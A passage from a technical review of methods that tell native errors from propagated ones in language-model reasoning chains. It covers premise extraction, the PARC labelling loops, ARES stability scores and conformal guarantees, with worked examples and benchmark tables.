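| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.3 | 97.6 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
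| Qwen 2.5 32B | 84.1 | 95.4 | 72.6 | 88.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.5 | 86.2 | 57.7 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.6 | 89.3 | 51.0 | 82.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67.4 | 63.5 | 55.9 | 59.7 |

Llama 3.1 70B found about 97% of the links on each of the four sources. Qwen 2.5 7B found 60% to 64% on three of them. Its published figure for the fourth, Orca-Math, is 72.6%, but that average includes a row of results identical to Llama 70B's, probably because of a copying mistake.

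Mukherjee and colleagues argue that recall matters more than precision. If the model lists step 1 as an extra premise of step 4, the verifier must read one more line but can still check the subtraction. If the model leaves out step 2, the verifier can't confirm that $36 is the cost and may reject the step, as it did in the rainfall problem. A missing link can also change the labels of later steps.

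Even high recall leaves many graphs incomplete. The average graph in the paper has 10.4 links. If each model missed links at random at its GSM8K rate, GPT-4o would recover every link in about 55% of graphs that size, and Llama 70B in about 77%. The real shares are likely higher because misses probably cluster in difficult chains.

High recall alone isn't enough, because a model could reach 100% by naming every earlier step, and each step would then be checked against the full context again. On the average graph, naming the question and every earlier step would give a precision of roughly 34%. Llama 3.1 8B did better on MATH, with a precision of 51%, but about half of the links it named were still unnecessary.

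### How much the filter removes

Mukherjee and colleagues averaged their graph statistics over 1,370 graphs, although PERL has only 607 chains, and they don't explain the difference. The average graph has 7.3 steps, a longest path of 6.0, about 1.4 links per step and a maximum width of 1.9, so it has about two steps in parallel at its widest point.

We can estimate from these figures how much text a premise-only check leaves out. A full-context check of a step includes every earlier step, so the checks for a chain of n steps include n(n − 1)/2 earlier steps in total. For n = 7.3 that is 23, or about 3.2 per check. A premise-only check keeps about 1.4 of these and removes 1.7. If some of the links start at the question, which the verifier sees anyway, the number removed rises to perhaps two or a little more. PERL's chains are shorter, averaging 6.0 steps, and the same calculation gives little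 more than one step removed per check.

The number of earlier steps removed also varies by position, from none for the first step to about five of six for the last step of an average chain.

Most of the steps the filter removes are the working that led to the premises, since only about 1.3 steps per chain lie off the longest path. When a verifier checks step 5 of the pencil chain against the profit alone, the filter has left out steps 1 to 3, even though step 5 depends on all of them. On chains like these, the filter mainly stops the verifier from rechecking earlier working. Any benefit from removing unrelated material should be larger on longer or more branched chains.

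Long reasoning traces are very different. A step in one of QwQ-32B's 456-node traces has about 228 earlier nodes on average, and only one or two of them are premises, so the filter removes more than 99% of the text.

### Longer traces and newer models

Most recent pipelines make one decision per step. *When the Chain Breaks* makes one GPT-5 call for each verifiable step. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) goes through a trace in order and picks each step's parents from the steps before it. It then merges unbranched runs of steps into single nodes to keep the graph compact. This makes a long trace easier to read but hides the individual links needed to find a native error.

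Lee and colleagues measured how well this works on long traces. They too ask for all the incoming links of one node at a time, because a reply covering the whole graph would be very long. Four of them drew the links in 31 mathematics and science traces by hand. The best model they tried, Gemini 3 Pro, reached an F1 of 0.646 against those links. This score isn't comparable with those on PERL, because a link counts only if the model also assigns the right one of 14 types. The human annotators agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha (which corrects for chance) of 0.92 out of a possible 1, so vagueness in the scheme doesn't explain the model's score.

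The score rose to 0.869 on 30 other traces, where the authors edited links that the model had proposed. Some of the difference may come from the traces, but people who start from a model's answer tend to leave much of it unchanged. PERL also started from a model's labels, so the agreement it found in 67 of 71 samples may be too high.

*Interventional Grounding Audits* (2026) also finds links by experiment, changing what one premise asserts and checking which steps change in response. This measures causal rather than logical dependence, and it requires at least one extra run per premise. With GPT-4o on 50 problems from ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented creatures, the method had a precision of 79% and a recall of 82%. It found all 150 links to premises that determine what a step concludes. The 33 links it missed were to premises that introduce a character, such as "Alex is a wumpus".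 A simpler comparison of text strings did almost as well, with an F1 of 0.787 against 0.806. The puzzles are also far more regular than ordinary mathematical writing.

Whatever the method, the reply may be malformed, for example by citing a step that doesn't exist, a later step or the step itself. The PARC prompt forbids a step from being its own premise, but a few lines of code can enforce all these rules exactly. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (Bąba and Chudziak, 2026) compared code with a model as the checker, using graphs of the claims in 112 short texts. Gemini 3.7 Flash caught nearly all the planted structural defects, but it also wrongly flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and its verdict on 6.2% of them varied between identical runs. The code made neither kind of mistake and took about a millisecond per graph. However, it can't detect a missing link, because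 a graph without the arrow from step 2 to step 4 is still well formed.

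## How native errors are separated from propagated ones

Once every step has its list of premises, Mukherjee and colleagues use a language model to test each step for a native error. A short program then follows the premise links to find propagated errors.

### Two tests for a native error

The mathematical check gives the model a single step, without the question or any other context. The model has to decide whether the step contains a wrong arithmetic or algebraic result, and to answer "correct" if the step contains no calculation. An error such as "The profit is 49 − 36 = $23" can be recognized from the step alone.

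In the consistency check, the model receives only the question, the premises and the step, and decides whether the step follows. It looks for a misreading of the premises, an invalid deduction or an unsupported assumption. The model is instructed to assume that the premises are right, so "98 × 0.50 = $49" should pass even if one of its premises is wrong.

A step that fails either check is a native error. The two checks overlap, but each can catch errors that the other can't. "The shop has 12 × 6 = 72 pencils" passes the mathematical check because the multiplication is correct, but it fails the consistency check because it contradicts the question. If the model had written only "The profit is $23", the mathematical check would have had no calculation to test, and the consistency check would have had to include the subtraction. Which check catches an error therefore depends partly on how much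 working the model writes out.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that models often confuse the two kinds of native error, so they merge the two in scoring. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) separates them with a process reward model that first predicts whether a step contains a mathematical error or a consistency error, then combines these predictions into a single reward.

The consistency check can fail because the prompt always includes the question, which may contradict a wrong premise. For step 3 of the pencil chain, the model must accept both that the shop bought 12 boxes of 8 and that it has 98 pencils. If the model rejects step 3 because of this contradiction, a propagated error is labeled native. The instruction not to check the premises should prevent this, but nothing ensures that the model follows it.

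### Passing the label along the graph

With the premises already found, the rest of the procedure (Algorithm 1 in the PARC paper) comes down to two loops:

```
for k = 1 to n:
    if has_math_error(step[k]) or not follows(step[k], question, premises[k]):
        label[k] = native
    else:
        label[k] = correct

for k = 1 to n:
    if label[k] == correct and some j in premises[k] has label[j] != correct:
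        label[k] = propagated
```

The first loop calls the model twice per step. Finding the premises takes one more call per step, which brings the total for the pencil chain to 15 calls, compared with 5 for a full-context check of every step. The second loop doesn't call the model and checks each link at most once, so the average graph needs about ten lookups. One pass through the steps in order is enough, though Mukherjee and colleagues describe this stage as a depth-first search. Premises always come earlier in the chain, so they already have their final labels when the loop reaches the step that uses them.

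The second loop checks whether a premise is "not correct", which covers propagated errors as well as native ones. Suppose step 4 had the subtraction right and gave a profit of $13. Its premises would be step 2, which is correct, and step 3, which is a propagated error. If only native errors counted, step 4 would keep the label "correct", although $13 is a dollar too high because of the miscounted pencils. Instead, the loop labels step 4 a propagated error because of step 3, and then step 5 because of step 4.

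This follows from the definition, which says that a correct step must have correct premises. Write V(k) = 1 if step k passes both tests and C(k) = 1 if its final label is "correct", and let both be 0 otherwise. With C(0) = 1 for the question,

C(k) = V(k) × the product of C(j) over all premises j of step k.

Replacing each C(j) by the same formula, and continuing back to the question, gives

C(k) = the product of V(j) over step k and every step with a path to it.

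A step is therefore a propagated error if it passes its own tests and at least one step upstream fails. The definition includes every upstream step, not just the direct premises, because a consistency check only shows that a step is right if its premises are right. In the example, the check on the $13 profit shows that step 4 is right if steps 2 and 3 are, and the check on step 3 shows that it is right if step 1 is. Since step 1 is wrong, the two checks don't show whether $13 is the true profit.

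### The pencil chain with its labels

If every check works as intended, the original chain comes out like this:

| Step | Mathematical check | Consistency check | Faulty premise | Three-way label | First-error label | True statement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 12 × 8 = 98 pencils | fails | fails | none | native error | wrong | no |
| 2. The boxes cost $36 | passes | passes | none | correct | no label | yes |
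| 3. 98 × 0.50 = $49 | passes | passes | step 1 | propagated error | no label | no |
| 4. 49 − 36 = $23 | fails | fails | step 3 | native error | no label | no |
| 5. So the shop makes money | passes | passes | step 4 | propagated error | no label | yes |

We can compute several other kinds of label from the three-way ones. The earliest faulty step in a chain is a native error, because a propagated error depends on an earlier one, so the first-error label marks the first native error. The *Hard2Verify* prompt for finding the first wrong step includes a rule that a step is incorrect if it is based on earlier errors, but this rule can never change the answer, because any such step comes after the first error.

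Merging native and propagated errors gives the strict yes-or-no label that *Hard2Verify* uses. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asks a model for the same kind of label directly.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) treats the correctness of a single step as ill-defined after an error, and labels prefixes instead. A prefix runs from the start of the chain through a given step, and is faulty if it contains any error. The prefix ending at step 2 is therefore faulty, although step 2 itself is fine. Prefix labels can also be derived from the three-way labels, since a faulty prefix is one that contains a native error.

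This method can't determine whether each statement is true. Steps 3 and 5 are both propagated errors, but step 3 is false and step 5 is true. Someone has to rework both steps from correct premises to learn this.

### Two faults in one step

Step 4 starts from an incorrect revenue figure and then subtracts incorrectly. The second loop relabels only steps that passed both tests, so step 4 stays a native error, and that label doesn't indicate that the revenue figure is also wrong.

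| | All premises correct | At least one faulty premise |
|---|---|---|
| Passes both tests | correct | propagated error |
| Fails at least one test | native error | native error |

Someone who sees the label "native error" and redoes the subtraction will get $13, which is still a dollar too high. The graph contains the missing information, because step 3 has its own label. A program could record whether each step passed its tests and whether its premises are sound, without extra computation.

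Double faults, where a step has a native error and also rests on a faulty premise, are probably common. The faulty chains in PERL average roughly two native errors each, and because the graphs are so narrow, many of the later steps with native errors probably also rest on a faulty premise. The annotation prompt calls for a list of errors, so a step can have more than one, but the published counts place each step in a single category.

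A propagated error can also have two sources. Step 5 inherits from the bad subtraction in step 4 and, further back, from the miscount in step 1. *AudioProcessBench* gives a propagated error the type of its source "whenever possible". If both sources are calculation errors, step 5 gets that type. If the error in step 1 had been a misreading of the question instead, the rule wouldn't settle which of the two types to give step 5.

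The loop can also mark too many steps as errors when one step makes several claims. Suppose the model had written the pencil count and the cost of the boxes in a single step. The program would mark any later step that used only the cost as a propagated error, even if the cost were correct, because it records that the combined step is faulty but not which claim is wrong.

### True statements on false grounds

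Step 5 is a propagated error even though the shop does make money, because the chain gives no good reason to believe that it does. If the boxes had cost $48.50 in total, the same miscount would have made a 50-cent loss look like a 50-cent profit. Calling a step a propagated error therefore means that the reasoning given fails to establish it, whether or not it is true.

The reference labels in PERL may not follow this rule consistently. They come from o1-preview, which used descriptions of the error types and compared each solution with the known answer. It didn't run the second loop on its own premise links. It could reasonably have labeled a step like step 5 correct, and the scoring would then count the loop's "propagated error" as a mistake.

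A model can also reach a true statement by ignoring a mistake it has already written down. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured how often this happens after a planted error. They took solutions that a model had got right, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. On GSM8K, where the alteration changed a number or an arithmetic operation, the results for Gemma-2-9B-IT were:

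- 94.5% of continuations reached the right answer without mentioning the error.
- 1.6% pointed out the error and corrected it.
- 3.9% followed the error to a wrong answer.

The share that followed the error rose to 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of harder reasoning tasks. The planted errors there were false statements instead of changed numbers, but in Jia and Mu's matched comparisons, difficulty accounted for nearly all of the difference. The split between silent and open correction is less certain because it changed a lot with the wording of the judging model's prompt. Gemma is also a small model, and it may treat a planted mistake differently from one of its own.

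Silent recovery, where a later step uses the correct value without acknowledging an earlier error, is hard to label. Suppose step 1 gives a count of 98 and step 3 reads "96 × 0.50 = $48". Step 3 is correct if its premise is the question, but a native error if its premise is step 1. If step 1 is a premise but the model accepts 96 because the question supports it, the procedure's second loop labels step 3 a propagated error. PERL's chains with inserted errors hardly test silent recovery, because GPT-4o rewrote the later steps to follow the error.

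### Chains that correct themselves

Reasoning models often correct their own mistakes. Suppose that after step 3 the model writes, "Wait, 12 × 8 is 96, so the revenue is $48." This sentence is correct, and the question alone is enough to check it, so step 1 is by definition not one of its premises. Later steps that use the $48 link to the correction and can be correct too. Steps 1 and 3 keep their error labels because links only run forward, so later steps can't change earlier labels.

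This works only if the premise finder leaves step 1 out of the correction's premises. The correction mentions the 98 pencils to reject them, but a model could easily conclude that it relies on them. The consistency check would then compare the correction with step 1, which it contradicts, and probably fail the correction. The method would then label the correction a native error and every step built on the correct revenue a propagated error.

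Researchers disagree about whether a mistake that is later corrected should still be labeled an error. *OPV* (2025) instructs its verifier to count a step as correct if a later revision properly repairs it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) instead treats the later correction as evidence that the earlier step was wrong, even when the chain reaches the right answer. The OPV rule makes sense for judging whether the finished solution is sound, but the mistake should keep its error label when the goal is to judge which steps are right as written, as in PARC.

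*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) gives rules for labeling the steps that follow a mistake. A step that builds on the mistake is labeled incorrect ("Error Propagation"). A step that corrects it, or begins a new approach without errors, is labeled correct ("Error Cessation"). Each step gets a single yes-or-no label, which doesn't distinguish native errors from propagated ones.

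Their reason for the second rule is that existing process reward models judge recovered solutions badly. They tested three on solutions with the right final answer, some free of mistakes and some with mistakes that the model had gone on to correct. This table gives the share of solutions judged correctly:

| Process reward model | No mistakes | Mistakes later corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
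| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |

Yang and colleagues blame training data that either marks every step after the first error as wrong or leaves those steps out. Their process reward model, trained on labels that follow the two rules, had an F1 of 0.83 on individual steps, compared with 0.77 for the best of the others. The test labels follow the same rules, though, so part of that lead may come from learning those rules.

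The extra labels made a smaller difference to the answers. Yang and colleagues trained one version on all the labels and another on the same solutions cut off at the first error, then used each to pick the best of 64 attempts at each problem. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the version trained on all the labels picked a right answer 79.2% of the time, and the other 78.0%. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a harder competition, they got seven and six right.

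Applying the rules also takes a capable model. Human reviewers accepted a label only if both the verdict and the explanation were reasonable, and they accepted 96.3% of o1's labels but only 66.8% of GPT-4o's. Premise links would make it more mechanical to tell whether a step starts afresh or builds on the mistake, since that depends on whether any path connects them. The difficulty would then be finding the links.

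### Miscopied values

A miscopied step 3, such as "89 × 0.50 = $44.50", would pass the mathematical check but fail the consistency check, while the actual step 3 passes both. The two checks thus separate miscopied values from wrong values that were copied correctly, without a special rule.

The annotation prompt for PERL is less clear. It classes a step that "uses a wrong value of a variable" as a logical inconsistency, but its examples of an accumulation error include "using wrong intermediate results". Both phrases describe the real step 3, since 98 is both a wrong value and a wrong intermediate result. A careful reader can work out what Mukherjee and colleagues mean, but o1-preview had to choose between these descriptions thousands of times when it made the reference labels.

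The full-context baseline uses the same wording, so its error types overlap too. The model must choose among them directly, and the overlap may be one reason why it recognises so few propagated errors. In the PARC procedure, the second loop assigns the label, so no model has to make that choice. But if o1-preview called a faithfully copied wrong value a logical inconsistency, the loop's correct label would be scored as wrong.

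### Premises that nobody wrote down

Step 4 calculates profit by subtracting the cost of the boxes from the revenue. This is right only if the shop has no other costs, an assumption that isn't stated in the question or the chain. The assumption is fair in a school exercise but could be a serious mistake in a company's accounts.

The consistency prompt doesn't settle such cases. It tells the model to reject a step that contradicts its premises and accept one that it can infer directly from them, but a step with a missing assumption may fit neither description. The guidelines underneath mention unsupported assumptions, so a strict reader would choose "native error", while a lenient one would fill in the assumption and choose "correct".

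Models seem to lean towards leniency. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025, later updated with newer models) studies explanations of moral judgements about scenes shown in a picture and described in text. The researchers took explanations they had checked for errors and removed a critical premise or step, added a contradiction, or invented a detail. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were asked whether an explanation contained an error and of which kind. People judged only whether there was an error.

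| Change to the explanation | Detected by models | Detected by people |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 30–68% | 39% |
| Contradiction | 70–94% | 69% |
| Invented detail | 50–88% | 66% |

Repeating the question didn't solve the problem. On a smaller set, with five calls per explanation, every call found the contradictions, but only 28% of calls found the omissions. For 58% of the omissions, all five calls missed the error, so a majority vote would have missed it too.

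The wording of the prompt made more difference. Detection of omissions rose from 31% with a general question to 79% with a prompt that described the types of error, while false alarms stayed at 20% of the clean explanations. A prompt aimed at omissions raised detection to 90% but wrongly flagged half of the clean explanations. Park and colleagues give conflicting accounts of which wording was used for the main results, so the 30–68% range could be a fair measure of the models' ability or an underestimate.

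We can't apply these percentages to mathematics, because moral explanations leave far more unsaid than arithmetic does, and the models judged whole explanations instead of single steps. But omissions are probably harder to detect than contradictions in mathematics too, since only contradictions are visible in the text.

In a premise-only check, if the $36 cost is missing from the premises of step 4, either the writer or the premise finder could have left it out. A prompt that is strict about omissions will therefore also mark correct steps as wrong when the premise finder missed a link.

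### How faults in the procedure spread

Each check in the first loop assumes the premises are correct, so a wrong verdict on one step doesn't affect later checks, but the second loop does carry wrong verdicts forward. This table shows the label a step should have and the label it gets.

| Fault | The step itself | Later steps that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm on a correct step | correct → native | correct → propagated |
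| False alarm on a propagated error | propagated → native | no change |
| Missed native error, premises correct | native → correct | propagated → correct, unless another error reaches them |
| Missed native error, a premise faulty | native → propagated | no change |
| Missed link to the only faulty premise, step still passes | propagated → correct | propagated → correct, unless another error reaches them |
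| Missed link, correct step fails for lack of support | correct → native | correct → propagated |
| Extra link from a faulty step to a correct one | correct → propagated | correct → propagated |

For example, if both checks missed the bad subtraction in step 4, that step would be labeled a propagated error because it uses the faulty revenue. The chain would then seem to contain only one native error, and anyone who corrected the pencil count would expect the profit to be correct without another fix.

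Two of these faults can also occur together. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* warns that checking steps in order tends to flag the step where a mistake becomes visible rather than the one that introduced it. The earlier step is then marked correct, and the later one is wrongly labeled the native error.

Simple calculations illustrate how quickly faults add up if they occur independently and at the same rate everywhere.

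Suppose a chain has seven correct steps, each resting on the one before, and each with a 3% chance of a false alarm. The last step keeps its correct label only if all seven pass. The probability of that is 0.97⁷, or about 81%, so the last step is wrongly labelled about 19% of the time. In 3% of cases the false alarm is on the last step itself, and in the other 16% the step inherits one from earlier in the chain. On average, 0.8 of the seven steps are wrongly labelled, but only 0.2 are false alarms themselves. In a chain of fifty steps, the chance that the last one is wrongly labelled rises to 78%. Each step faces two tests, so each test would need a false-alarm rate of about 1.5% to keep the combined rate for the step at 3%.

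Missed links, by contrast, hide errors. If the premise finder catches 90% of links, it finds every link in a five-link path with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. In the other 41% of cases, the error label stops at the first missed link, and the steps after it appear correct. However, the step that lost its premise may still fail its consistency check for lack of support, or the label may arrive by another path. A second, separate path of five links would raise the chance that the label arrives to 83%.

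An extra premise does little harm to the consistency check, but it can make the second loop mislabel a step. An extra link changes no labels if a path already connects the two steps, but one from step 1 to step 2 would make the loop label the correct cost of the boxes a propagated error. PERL's graphs are almost straight lines, so most extra links in them probably join steps that a path already connects. In a long trace with many branches, more of them would join unrelated steps.

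Real faults are unlikely to be independent. A model that misreads one step will tend to misread similar steps in the same chain, so for a given average fault rate, more chains have no faults and the rest have more faults each. You et al. try to limit the spread of faults by removing unsound steps before checking later ones.

By reviewing the native errors first, a person using PARC can correct much of the mislabeling caused by false alarms. After overturning a false alarm, they can rerun the second loop to clear every label that came only from it, without calling the model again.

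## Scoring each step with unsound steps removed

PARC checks each step as if its premises were correct, then relabels the steps that rest on a faulty premise. ARES (Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability), a method by You and colleagues, instead removes unsound steps before checking the next one. A propagated error then fails its own check because the claim it relies on has been removed.

In the pencil chain, ARES removes step 1 because of its miscount and keeps step 2 because it follows from the question. When the verifier reaches step 3, it has the question and the $36 cost but nothing about 98 pencils, so "98 × 0.50 = $49" has no support. ARES doesn't need premise links for this because it checks each step against all the surviving claims.

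### The stability score

ARES (You et al.) divides the text into two kinds of claim. Base claims, b₁ to bₙ, are the statements the chain starts from, such as the facts in the question, and ARES doesn't check them. Derived claims, d₁ to dₘ, are the steps the model adds.

An entailment model E takes a set of claims S and another claim d, and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how likely S is to entail d. In most of the experiments, E is a prompted language model that picks one of seven phrases, which the researchers convert to numbers. For example, "Very Likely" is 1, "Likely" is 0.8, "Neutral" is 0.5 and "Very Unlikely" is 0.

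If E only ever returned 0 or 1, each claim would either stay or go. With a score of 0.8, ARES keeps the claim in 80% of cases and averages over the possibilities. The stability score of the k-th derived claim is

τₖ = the sum, over every subset S of the earlier claims, of Pr(S) × E(S, dₖ)

where Pr(S) is the probability that exactly the claims in S have survived.

Suppose the entailment model gives the miscount in step 1 an uncertain score of 0.2, and step 3 scores 1 when the 98 pencils are among the premises and 0 when they aren't. Then τ for step 3 is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. If two later steps both used the pencil count, it would be among the premises for both or for neither, so a final step that needed both would also score 0.2. Multiplying the two steps' separate scores would give 0.04, because it would count the same uncertainty twice.

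Pr(S) builds up one claim at a time. Each base claim has a prior probability pᵢ of being kept. With aᵢ = 1 for a kept claim and aᵢ = 0 for a dropped one,

Pr(a₁, …, aₙ) = the product over i of pᵢ^(aᵢ) × (1 − pᵢ)^(1 − aᵢ)

In the published paper, the last exponent is aᵢ instead of 1 − aᵢ, which must be a slip. With pᵢ = 0.95, the printed formula would give a kept claim a factor of 0.95 × 0.05 and a dropped one a factor of 1. The research group's post on DebugML has the correct exponent. For each derived claim with score e, the probability is then multiplied by e if the claim is kept and by 1 − e if it is dropped. Both the paper and the post leave out the 1 − e factor, but this doesn't affect the results because the algorithm draws the claims correctly.

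### Sampling the premises

The number of subsets doubles with every claim, so nobody can compute the sum for a long chain. ARES estimates it by sampling:

1. Keep each base claim with probability pᵢ.
2. Ask the entailment model how strongly the kept claims support the next derived claim, and record the score.
3. Keep that derived claim with probability equal to its score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to the end of the chain.

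This whole pass runs N times, and the estimate of τₖ is the average of the N scores for claim k. A claim with an average below a chosen threshold counts as an error.

You and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate in the chain is within ε of the true τ if

N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

The proof starts with one claim, whose N scores are independent numbers between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that their average is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). The chance that at least one of m claims is off by that much is at most m times this limit. Setting 2m·e^(−2Nε²) equal to δ and solving for N gives the bound. For ten derived claims with ε = δ = 0.1, it is ln(200)/0.02 = 264.9, so 265 samples are enough. Fifty claims need only 346, but halving ε to 0.05 means ten claims need 1,060. The DebugML post leaves out the m and gets a smaller bound of 150 samples,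 which covers only a single claim.

### What the guarantee covers

The theorem bounds the sampling error, which is the gap between the estimate and τ, but τ is itself defined by the entailment model E. If E returned 1 for every input, the estimates would match τ exactly and every faulty step would pass. You et al. describe the result as a certified guarantee of a step's soundness, but this is true only relative to E.

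A guarantee about actual correctness needs labelled examples. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) provides one using conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from a held-out set of labelled problems. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) summarises the procedure. A claim is coherently factual if it and all its ancestors in a dependency graph are correct, the same condition PARC sets for a "correct" step. The method gives each claim a risk score, deletes those above the threshold, and then deletes any claim that has lost an ancestor.

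*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) proves that, with n labelled problems, the probability that everything left is coherently factual lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). For α = 0.1 and 100 problems, that is between 90% and 91%. According to *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (2026), the guarantee holds even if the learned risk score is inaccurate. A bad score should only make the method delete more correct claims. The guarantee holds on average over problems like the labelled ones, but doesn't apply to any particular chain.

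### A worked example

ClaimTrees is a synthetic dataset that You and colleagues built to contain propagated errors. Its rules link meaningless symbols, so "VD → H3" means anyone who has VD can derive H3. The researchers take a valid chain of these derivations and delete one rule from the base claims. The step that uses the missing rule is then unsound, and so is every step after it.

In the paper's example, the only starting fact is D8. The first four derived claims lead to VD, and this table lists the next four.

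| Claim | ARES | Full-context check | Base claims only | Judge | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Use VD → H3 to derive H3 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | sound |
| 6. Use H3 → AZ to derive AZ | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | sound |
| 7. Use AZ → SG to derive SG | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | unsound |
| 8. Use SG → C6 to derive C6 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | unsound |

There is no rule AZ → SG, so all four methods reject claim 7. Claim 8 uses a rule that exists, but the rule needs SG, which no sound step derives. The full-context check accepts claim 8 because its premises still include claim 7, and therefore SG. The judge, which assesses all the steps in one call, also accepts claim 8. ARES rejects it because removing claim 7 leaves no premise that supplies SG. Checking against the base claims alone also rejects claim 8, but it wrongly rejects claim 5, which depends on four earlier derivations.

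The two sound claims score about 0.8 because ARES sometimes leaves out a base claim. It keeps each one with probability 0.95, to avoid overloading the model with text. Claim 5 depends on six base claims, and the chance of keeping all six is 0.95⁶, or about 0.74. Claim 6 depends on seven, which gives 0.70. The reported scores are a little higher, perhaps because the entailment model sometimes judges a claim to be entailed even when a premise is missing.

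### Separating the two kinds of error with two scores

ARES gives claims 7 and 8 the same score, although claim 7 is a native error and claim 8 a propagated one. That is enough to decide which steps to trust, but not which to repair. You and colleagues don't combine ARES with the full-context check, which they treat as a rival, but the two scores together separate the cases:

| | ARES high | ARES low |
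|---|---|---|
| Full-context high | sound | propagated error |
| Full-context low | possible correction of an earlier error | native error |

A propagated error follows from the chain as written, so it passes when all earlier steps are included and fails once the faulty claim is removed. A native error fails in both cases. Steps that fail only when the faulty claim is included should be rare. They could arise from silent recovery, when a step contradicts an earlier mistake but follows from the question.

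A longer example in the paper gives a rough test. It comes from CaptainCookRecipes, a dataset the researchers made from graphs of cooking tasks by removing one ingredient. In an omelette recipe without the cilantro, 12 of the 16 steps are unsound. Comparing the two scores correctly classifies the first, chopping the cilantro, as a native error and the last eight as propagated errors. But it wrongly classifies "beat the contents of the bowl" and "heat the oil" as native, because the full-context check gave them 0 even though they follow from earlier steps. The remaining unsound step, adding the cilantro to the bowl, could count as either native or propagated, since it assumes the missing ingredient again.

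Mistakes in the full-context check thus carry over to the comparison. If that check rejects step 3 of the pencil chain for contradicting the question, the step looks like a native error, which can also happen in PARC. If ARES wrongly drops a sound claim, the correct steps that depend on it look like propagated errors.

Steps that draw a true conclusion from false premises are a separate problem. PARC labels "So the shop makes money" a propagated error, but an entailment model that does the arithmetic could derive it from the prices in the question, and both scores would then be high. ARES tests whether the surviving claims support a statement by any route, so its score for such steps depends on how much of the derivation the entailment model can do itself.

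### Results on propagated errors

You et al. tested ARES with two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-4B. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for sound and unsound steps. For each method, they chose the threshold on one fifth of the data and tested on the rest, repeating this five times.

| Dataset | Model | ARES | Full-context | Base claims only | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
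| ClaimTrees | GPT-4o-mini | 0.903 | 0.491 | 0.619 | 0.628 |
| ClaimTrees | Qwen3-4B | 0.723 | 0.480 | 0.521 | 0.502 |
| CaptainCookRecipes | GPT-4o-mini | 0.633 | 0.428 | 0.589 | 0.530 |
| CaptainCookRecipes | Qwen3-4B | 0.517 | 0.384 | 0.367 | 0.366 |
| PRMBench | GPT-4o-mini | 0.640 | 0.596 | 0.484 | 0.643 |
| PRMBench | Qwen3-4B | 0.636 | 0.641 | 0.530 | 0.675 |
| DeltaBench | GPT-4o-mini | 0.708 | 0.699 | 0.594 | 0.381 |
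| DeltaBench | Qwen3-4B | 0.498 | 0.506 | 0.579 | 0.494 |

The paper's main result with GPT-4o-mini is an average of 72.1%, about 8 points above the average obtained by taking the best competing method on each dataset. ClaimTrees accounts for roughly 85% of that lead.

On ClaimTrees, the lead grows with the length of the chain. These are the macro-F1 scores with GPT-4o-mini when ARES always keeps every base claim:

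| Derived steps | ARES, graded scores | ARES, yes-or-no scores | Full-context | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.873 | 0.891 | 0.673 | 0.803 |
| 10 | 0.936 | 0.962 | 0.538 | 0.750 |
| 20 | 0.978 | 0.963 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| 30 | 0.971 | 0.969 | 0.387 | 0.482 |
| 50 | 0.890 | 0.886 | 0.340 | 0.385 |

You and colleagues report at least 89% on chains of up to 50 steps. The graded score at 50 steps in this table matches that, but the 0.95 setting gives 0.867. The full-context score of 0.340 is about what a verifier would get by accepting every step. Each unsound step after the first follows from the one before, so a check that leaves the errors in place gives no grounds for rejecting it.

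In another experiment, the researchers inserted false rules that no later step used. The judge and the full-context check then did about as well as ARES, with most scores above 0.96. ARES's advantage therefore comes from handling propagated errors. ClaimTrees is an easy test of that ability, because everything after the first error is unsound. A program that found the first unsupported step and rejected the rest of the chain would get the same labels right.

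### Results on existing benchmarks

PRMBench pairs mathematical solutions with altered versions that contain errors. According to the paper's text, ARES is the best method on this benchmark with GPT-4o-mini, but in its table the judge scores slightly higher, 0.643 to 0.640. The difference is well within the variation between folds. With Qwen3-4B, the judge leads 0.675 to 0.636.

On DeltaBench, which has much longer chains, ARES with GPT-4o-mini scored far above the judge but only 0.009 above the full-context check, so removing unsound steps added almost nothing. According to the DebugML post, the judge matched ARES on DeltaBench, which contradicts the 0.381 in the paper. With Qwen3-4B, ARES scored close to chance. You et al. found that this model often accepts the next claim whatever it is, and they say that ARES can only improve on an entailment model that already judges entailment correctly.

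They attribute the small gains to the labels. In natural datasets, errors propagate less, and annotators don't always mark the propagated ones. If an annotator accepts a step because it follows correctly from a mistake, ARES loses credit for rejecting it. DebugML adds that PRMBench chains are short, at about ten claims, and that few of their errors involve several premises. *When the Chain Breaks* points out that DeltaBench labels whole sections instead of sentences and leaves out errors that the model may have corrected later.

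The explanation is plausible, but the same results would appear if ARES had no advantage on ordinary mathematical writing. A dataset that labels propagated errors could show which is true. PERL has 741 steps with that label, but You and colleagues didn't use the dataset.

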